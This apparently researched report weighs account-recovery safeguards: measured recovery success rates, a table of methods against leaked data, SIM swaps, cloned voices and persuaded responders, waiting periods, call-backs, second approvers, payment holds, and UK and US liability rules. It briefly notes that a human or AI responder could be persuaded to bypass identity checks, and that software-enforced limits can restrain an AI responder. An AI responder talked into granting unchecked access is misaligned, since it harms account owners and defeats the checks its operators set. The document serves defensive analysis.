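Two teams tested account recovery by acting as owners who had lost their second factor, such as the phone that produced their login codes, and regained access to about half of their accounts. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Adventures in Recovery Land*, succeeded at 52.6 per cent of 78 services. Amft and colleagues succeeded at 37 of 71 websites, failed at 30 and got no reply from four.

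These successes are good for forgetful owners but not necessarily for security. At 26 of the 37 websites where Amft and colleagues got back in, access to the email account was enough. Four websites asked for nothing after the first request. An attacker who controlled the mailbox and knew the password could therefore have removed the second factor in the same way.

Researchers saved backup codes for 39 websites, then acted as if they had lost those too. Twenty-two of the sites let them in without a code. At these sites, a recovery code, however strong, gave the owner another way in but didn't keep out anyone who could persuade the support staff.

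Two other websites asked the account's administrator to approve the request. The researchers were the only users, so the request and the approval went through the same mailbox, and they approved it themselves. Blessing and colleagues describe a similar weakness in apps that generate login codes. The apps' backup options often rely on texts, email, passwords or manual help.

The failures show how much owners depend on having prepared for recovery. Twenty-eight of the services in Gerlitz and colleagues' study never mentioned during setup that a user might lose the second factor. When the team tried to log in without it, 14 services neither linked to support nor suggested a backup. In Amft and colleagues' study, ten websites required the original second factor or the saved recovery method, and six offered no usable way to contact support.

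Amft and colleagues left out sites that required an existing contract, so their findings may not apply to banks. Their test accounts were also new and almost unused. Some websites let the researchers in because the account held little that needed protecting, while others refused because losing the account would do little harm.

### How the methods compare

The table rates each method, used alone, against four attacks. No experiment has compared all the methods, so the ratings are based on how they work and the failures described above. The last column lists the power that would let a human or AI responder defeat the method if persuaded to do so.

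| Method | Leaked data | Stolen phone number | Cloned voice | Persuaded responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare security key or passkey kept on one device | Resists | Resists | Resists | Fails if the responder can register a new key |
| Synced passkey | Resists | Fails if the number alone recovers the syncing account | Resists unless the voice helps recover the syncing account | Fails if a responder at the bank can replace it, or one at the syncing company can give access to it |
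| Saved recovery code | Resists | Resists | Resists unless the owner reads out the code | Fails if the responder can issue a new code |
| Code by text | Resists | Fails | Resists unless the voice helps take over the number | Fails if the responder can change the number |
| Code by email | Resists | Fails if the number recovers the mailbox | Resists unless the voice helps recover the mailbox | Fails if the responder can change the address |
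| Trusted contact | Resists if the contact checks who is asking | Weaker, because the request can come from the owner's number | May fail if the contact trusts the voice | Fails if the responder can add a contact |
| Document and remote face check | Weaker if the leak includes documents or photos | Resists | Resists the voice, but a deepfaked face may pass | Fails if the responder can approve a poor match |

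## Delays, call-backs and limits on what staff can change

Every identity check lets some impostors through, so the safeguards below are designed for cases where an impostor has passed or soon will. They give the account owner time to object, check the request through a channel the caller didn't choose, or limit what the caller can do next.

### Waiting periods and notices

With a waiting period, the organisation accepts the caller's proof but delays restoring access while it notifies every phone number and email address on file. It restores access only if nobody objects before the wait ends. An impostor with the right answers and a good voice clone can still fail, because the owner may see the notice and object. The delay doesn't help if the attacker controls all of those phone numbers and email addresses, or if the owner ignores the notice.

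Google's delay lasts from 6 hours to 30 days, depending on how risky the request looks, according to Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*. Google also cancels the request if the owner logs in normally during the wait, which protects people who use their account but never read the notice. Google can impose a delay even after a trusted contact has vouched for the requester, according to its *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*. That gives the owner another chance to stop the request if a cloned voice deceived the contact.

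Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in* warns that recovery can take "several days or more". Using a device that is already signed in to the account cancels the request.

An attacker who briefly gets into an account may change the contact details first, so that the owner doesn't receive later notices. Google may keep sending codes to the old details for seven days after such a change, according to Google's *Set up recovery options*.

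#### How owners react to a notice

Neither company appears to publish the share of fraudulent requests that owners stop. The closest measurement comes from an experiment on ordinary login alerts. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022) had people in the United States create an account for what appeared to be a psychology study. A week later, 119 of them received an email about a login they hadn't made. Only 26 (22 per cent) changed their password within 48 hours.

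Most people saw the alert but didn't know what to do about it. In the whole study, which also included people alerted to their own logins, 79 per cent saw the email. Roughly two in three did so straight away, and most of the rest took no more than a few hours. Of those who should have changed their password but didn't, 14 found the email suspicious, 11 said the login was theirs and eight didn't understand the message.

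Owners would probably react more often to a warning that someone was about to take over their bank account. The study account held nothing of value, and seven participants gave that as their reason for doing nothing. A recovery notice can also include a button to refuse the request, which is easier than changing a password.

#### A 24-hour delay in numbers

Suppose 10,000 recovery requests pass a bank's identity check in a year, and 100 of them come from impostors. The bank notifies the account owner of each request and waits 24 hours before granting it. If s is the chance that the owner sees the notice in time, and a is the chance that an owner who sees it stops the request, the delay prevents an average of 100 × s × a takeovers a year.

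If s is 80 per cent and a is 28 per cent, the delay prevents 22.4 per cent of takeovers, which is close to the rate at which people acted in Markert and colleagues' experiment. Successful takeovers fall from 100 to about 78, and the 9,900 genuine owners wait a total of 237,600 hours.

| Situation | Owner sees the notice | Owner then acts | Takeovers left out of 100 | Owners' hours per takeover prevented |
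|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners react as in the login experiment | 80% | 28% | 78 | 10,600 |
| Clearer notice | 80% | 70% | 44 | 4,200 |
| Clearer notice, but the attacker controls every address in four cases out of ten | 48% | 70% | 66 | 7,100 |
| Clearer notice, and only risky requests wait | 80% | 70% | 55 | 530 |

A clearer notice prevents many more takeovers without making honest owners wait longer. Extending the delay to 48 hours would double their wait but might reach few more people, since most people who read an alert do so within hours. A longer delay mainly helps owners who are ill, travelling or rarely online.

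The last row assumes that the bank's software flags 80 per cent of impostors and only 10 per cent of owners. Total waiting time then falls by 90 per cent, and the delay prevents 45 takeovers instead of 56. Real software may not separate the two groups this well.

### Call-backs and confirmation in an app

An owner who doesn't respond during a waiting period can lose the account. Instead of letting the request go through when the period ends, the bank can require the owner to confirm it.

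In a call-back, the responder hangs up and dials a phone number that was on file before the request. This stops an impostor who has leaked data, a cloned voice or a faked caller ID but doesn't control the owner's phone. It fails if the attacker has already taken the number or diverted its calls. It also wouldn't work for the woman who left her phone on the train, because the bank's call would reach whoever found it.

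The number used for a call-back must predate the attack. Clorox's help desk allegedly registered a new number during the attack, and a call-back to it would have reached the attackers. Staff must also choose the number independently of the caller. At Fideuram, phoning the law firm on its published number might have exposed the fraud.

Security specialists often recommend call-backs, but no published study appears to have measured how many fraudulent recoveries they stop.

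To confirm a change through an app, the bank describes it in a message to the registered phone and asks the owner to approve it. The app is tied to the device rather than the phone number, so a SIM swap alone doesn't defeat it. Some evidence for this method comes from logins. Google's phone prompts stopped 90 per cent of targeted attacks in its 2019 study, although only 55 per cent of owners passed them during recovery.

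An attacker can still trick the owner into approving. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) attributes 79 per cent of scam cases in the first half of 2025 to transfers that victims made themselves. In some phishing cases, victims gave away their login details and then approved the fraudulent payments in their banking app. A stricter identity check wouldn't have stopped these payments, because the real account holders approved them.

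Call-backs may even help such scammers by teaching customers to expect calls from their bank. Singapore's banks planned to send an in-app message whenever they phone a customer who approves transactions in the bank's app, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The customer can use the message to check that the call is genuine.

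### Limits on what one employee can do

#### A second approver

An organisation can require one employee to examine a recovery request and another, with a separate login, to approve it. This stops an attacker who has bribed or deceived only one of them. If each employee would independently grant 3 per cent of fraudulent requests, 0.09 per cent would get past both.

But two employees rarely judge a request independently. If the second reads the first one's notes and rejects only half of the fraudulent requests the first accepted, the attacker's chance of success is 1.5 per cent. The second employee helps more by checking something new, such as by phoning the owner's manager on a number from the staff directory. Requiring a second approver also takes more staff time for every recovery, and it doesn't stop an attacker who has two accomplices or two stolen staff logins. Experts recommend this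 measure for account recovery, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of its effect.

#### Software that blocks the change

The software can also block an employee from changing a phone number or password until it has recorded a successful check for that account. The same kind of enforced check can restrain an AI responder. In the Princeton study, blocking unchecked changes would have prevented the nine SIM swaps that carriers granted to callers who had passed no check, but not the 30 in which the caller passed one.

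Written rules are a weaker substitute for limits enforced by software. Amft and colleagues found that websites often didn't follow their own documented recovery procedures. An organisation that lets supervisors override the software also has to protect those supervisors' logins and review how they use them.

Nobody appears to have published before-and-after figures for changes to the help desks that served Clorox or Marks and Spencer, so those incidents don't show which changes work.

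#### Attempt limits shared across channels

Organisations can keep a single count of failed attempts for each account across the website, chat and phone. With a limit of three guesses in total, an attacker has a 0.03 per cent chance of guessing a random four-digit secret. That chance triples if each of the three channels allows three guesses, and it rises to 3 per cent over 100 calls if the phone line restarts the count with every call.

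A shared limit doesn't stop an attacker who guesses once on each of 10,000 accounts and would, on average, get one right. Only a comparison across accounts can catch that. Nobody appears to have published the effect of replacing separate limits with a shared one.

If an attacker deliberately uses up the allowed recovery attempts, a wait that grows after each failure harms the owner less than a permanent block, though the attacker could keep extending the wait.

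### Restrictions after access is restored

An organisation can let the caller back into the account but delay the actions that do lasting harm. The table draws on Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, DBS's *About Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, the Singapore banks' announcement, the Dutch central bank DNB's *Banks and payment institutions take action against payment fraud* and the law firm CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*.

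| Where | What starts the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A sensitive action that the user can't confirm with a device or key registered for at least a week | Up to 7 days |
| iPhones away from familiar places | Changing the Apple Account password or security settings | 1 hour, with a face or fingerprint check before and after |
| DBS, a Singapore bank | Activating a security token or logging in from a new device | At least 12 hours |
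| Major retail banks in Singapore | Payments that would remove more than half of a large balance within a day | 24 hours, or immediate rejection |
| Dutch banks | Changing the daily transfer limit | 4 hours |
| British banks | A payment that the bank reasonably suspects is fraudulent | Up to a further 72 hours |

Google restricts sensitive actions, including adding a forwarding address to a Gmail account. Without this restriction, an attacker could forward the owner's email and keep collecting password reset links from other companies.

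Computer Weekly's *Singapore to tighten digital banking security* reports that in December 2021, criminals used text messages and a fake website to steal at least S$8.5 million from 469 customers of OCBC Bank. Singapore's central bank then gave banks two weeks to introduce a 12-hour wait before activating new software tokens, which customers use to approve logins and payments. The wait prevents an attacker from registering a phone and emptying the account within minutes, but it doesn't stop an attacker who goes unnoticed for 12 hours.

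The 24-hour hold began in October 2025 and covers accounts holding at least S$50,000. An attacker who moved S$49,000 out of an account with S$100,000 would not trigger it, although other fraud checks might catch the payment. Banks announce the hold in their app or online banking and release the money automatically unless somebody cancels. If the attacker's phone has replaced the owner's, the notice goes to the attacker. Some banks also let customers release a held payment sooner by phoning the contact centre to verify it. If the centre relies on knowledge questions, an impostor may be able to lift the hold this way.

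It is hard to tell how well these restrictions work. Singapore's banks say that all their security measures together prevented S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, before the hold applied across the major banks. But Fintech News Singapore reports that phishing losses more than doubled to S$30.4 million in the first half of that year, when the 12-hour wait was already in force. Many of those cases were card payments made with details and codes that victims had disclosed, so the attackers may not have needed a new token.

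The Dutch figures look better. The four-hour wait gives customers time to check the story when scammers posing as bank staff ask them to raise their limit, according to Rabobank's *Check and change your daily limit*. Losses to such scams peaked at over €50 million in 2022 and were nearly €26 million in 2025, according to DutchNews' *Banks demand action from Meta, TikTok as fraud losses hit €26m* (2026), which credits the fall to tighter transfer limits and awareness campaigns. In 2025, however, losses rose while the number of victims fell by 14 per cent. Nobody compared customers with and without the limits, and the victims made these payments themselves, so the figures are weak evidence about account recovery.

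### Owners who can't wait or can't answer

Safeguards that contact the owner's phone fail when the phone is unavailable and the owner has no other way into the account. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users about their settings. Ten Google users and 17 Apple users could lose access if a single device or other means of access became unavailable. For 26 of these 27 people, that was their main phone. The survey left out Apple's recovery contacts and customer service, so some of the Apple users may have had another way to regain access.

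A long wait can also do harm. In *Apple ID recovery shows 6-day timer and no SMS received*, a thread on Apple's user forum, a contributor mentions waits of 3, 6 and 27 days and says support staff can't shorten them. This evidence is anecdotal. If no employee can shorten a wait, an impostor can't persuade one to do so, but neither can an owner with an urgent reason.

Travellers face Apple's one-hour delay more often, because by default it applies only away from familiar places such as home or work. The University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that users will have to wait an hour before some common troubleshooting steps.

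Customers of Singapore's banks complained in letters about holds on payments, and the banks and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) replied in a statement published by Mondo Visione (2025). The banks told customers to plan ahead for urgent payments, such as share purchases, because a hold could lead to fees. One customer asked for transfers to customers' own accounts elsewhere to be exempt. That would spare many honest people a delay, but it could help an attacker who had opened an account in the victim's name. The banks do exempt recurring payments and bills. MAS says that a "substantial number" of the payments banks flag are legitimate, but gives no figure.

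Notices can help an abuser who holds the victim's phone. The abuser receives the notice and can refuse the request. They may also be able to cancel an Apple or Google recovery just by using a device or login that still works. A notice sent to every known address can also reveal that the victim is trying to regain control. The victim needs a recovery route that avoids shared devices, such as a branch visit with trained staff who can withhold the notices. Staff would need strong proof of identity before agreeing, because an impostor would also want the notices withheld.

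Some disabled customers can't hear or speak on a call-back, and some older customers have no smartphone for an app. A bank can agree on an alternative with them in advance, such as a text conversation or a branch visit. There appear to be no published figures on how often either group gets locked out. In Google's 2019 study, roughly 6 per cent of users were still locked out after a week, but the study doesn't show how many of them lost their accounts for good.

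### Who pays when an impostor gets through

Liability affects which safeguards a bank will pay for. Suppose a waiting period costs a bank $3 per request in extra support calls and prevents one $10,000 theft in every 1,000 requests, an average of $10 per request. A bank that refunds every theft gains $7 per request from the delay. A bank that bears only a fifth of the losses spends $3 to save $2, so it has a financial reason not to introduce the delay. Neither calculation includes the time that honest owners spend waiting, so a fully liable bank may delay too many requests.

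#### United Kingdom

When an attacker gets into an account and makes a payment, UK law generally treats the payment as unauthorised. The bank must refund it unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Since October 2024, banks must also reimburse most customers who were tricked into sending money themselves. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* gives a limit of £85,000 per claim and says firms can deduct up to £100.

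The newer duty seems to have changed how banks behave. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation commissioned by the payments regulator, estimates that losses fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The policy cost firms £44 million to £56 million a year. Firms that previously had the most fraud reduced it the most, as one would expect if liability gave them a reason to improve. Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rules don't cover.

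The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found no sign that people were significantly less cautious, although firms had reimbursed 88 per cent of the money lost in claims covered by the refund policy over 18 months. This is evidence against the argument, often made by critics, that refunds will make customers careless. But customers made the payments themselves in these scams, so the results don't measure how liability affects account recovery.

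When a British bank uses its power to delay a suspicious payment, it must normally tell the customer why and cover any charges or interest that the delay causes, according to the law firm TLT. The bank also needs a factual basis for its suspicion.

#### United States

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, US consumers can dispute unauthorised electronic withdrawals and get refunds, the ABA Banking Journal explains. Who bears the loss is less clear when an impostor sends a wire transfer, often used for large sums. Courts have traditionally applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws on business transactions. According to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer* (2025), the test under Article 4A is whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. A customer could therefore bear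 the loss even though the impostor passed the bank's check.

New York's attorney general is challenging this approach in a lawsuit against Citibank. In January 2025 a federal trial judge ruled that the act can cover a fraudulent payment order that takes money from a consumer's account in connection with a wire transfer. An appeals court agreed to review the ruling (Orrick, *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers*, 2025). Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026) reports that the judges seemed responsive at an April 2026 hearing to Citibank's argument that the act excludes wire transfers. The appeal was still pending on 4 May 2026 (Cozen O'Connor, *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026).

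As far as the law permits, Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* makes customers responsible for transfers requested in their name, "whether or not authorized", provided the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. If the appeals court sides with Citibank, such terms will have more force, and US banks will have less reason to pay for the delays and call-backs that protect wire transfers.

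The United States appears to have no general equivalent of the British duty to refund people who were tricked into paying. New York is also pursuing that question in court. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss its suit against the operator of Zelle, a US payment network, over more than $1 billion in alleged scams (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). The ruling doesn't decide whether the operator is liable.

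AI agents make it harder to say which payments are unauthorised. If an assistant makes a payment a month after its owner cancelled the service, she didn't want the payment, but it isn't an ordinary theft. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect these agents to test the limits of existing consumer law.

Payment rules also cover only money. An owner who permanently loses an email account or family photos has no comparable right to a refund, whether an impostor took the account or the provider's safeguards locked them out.
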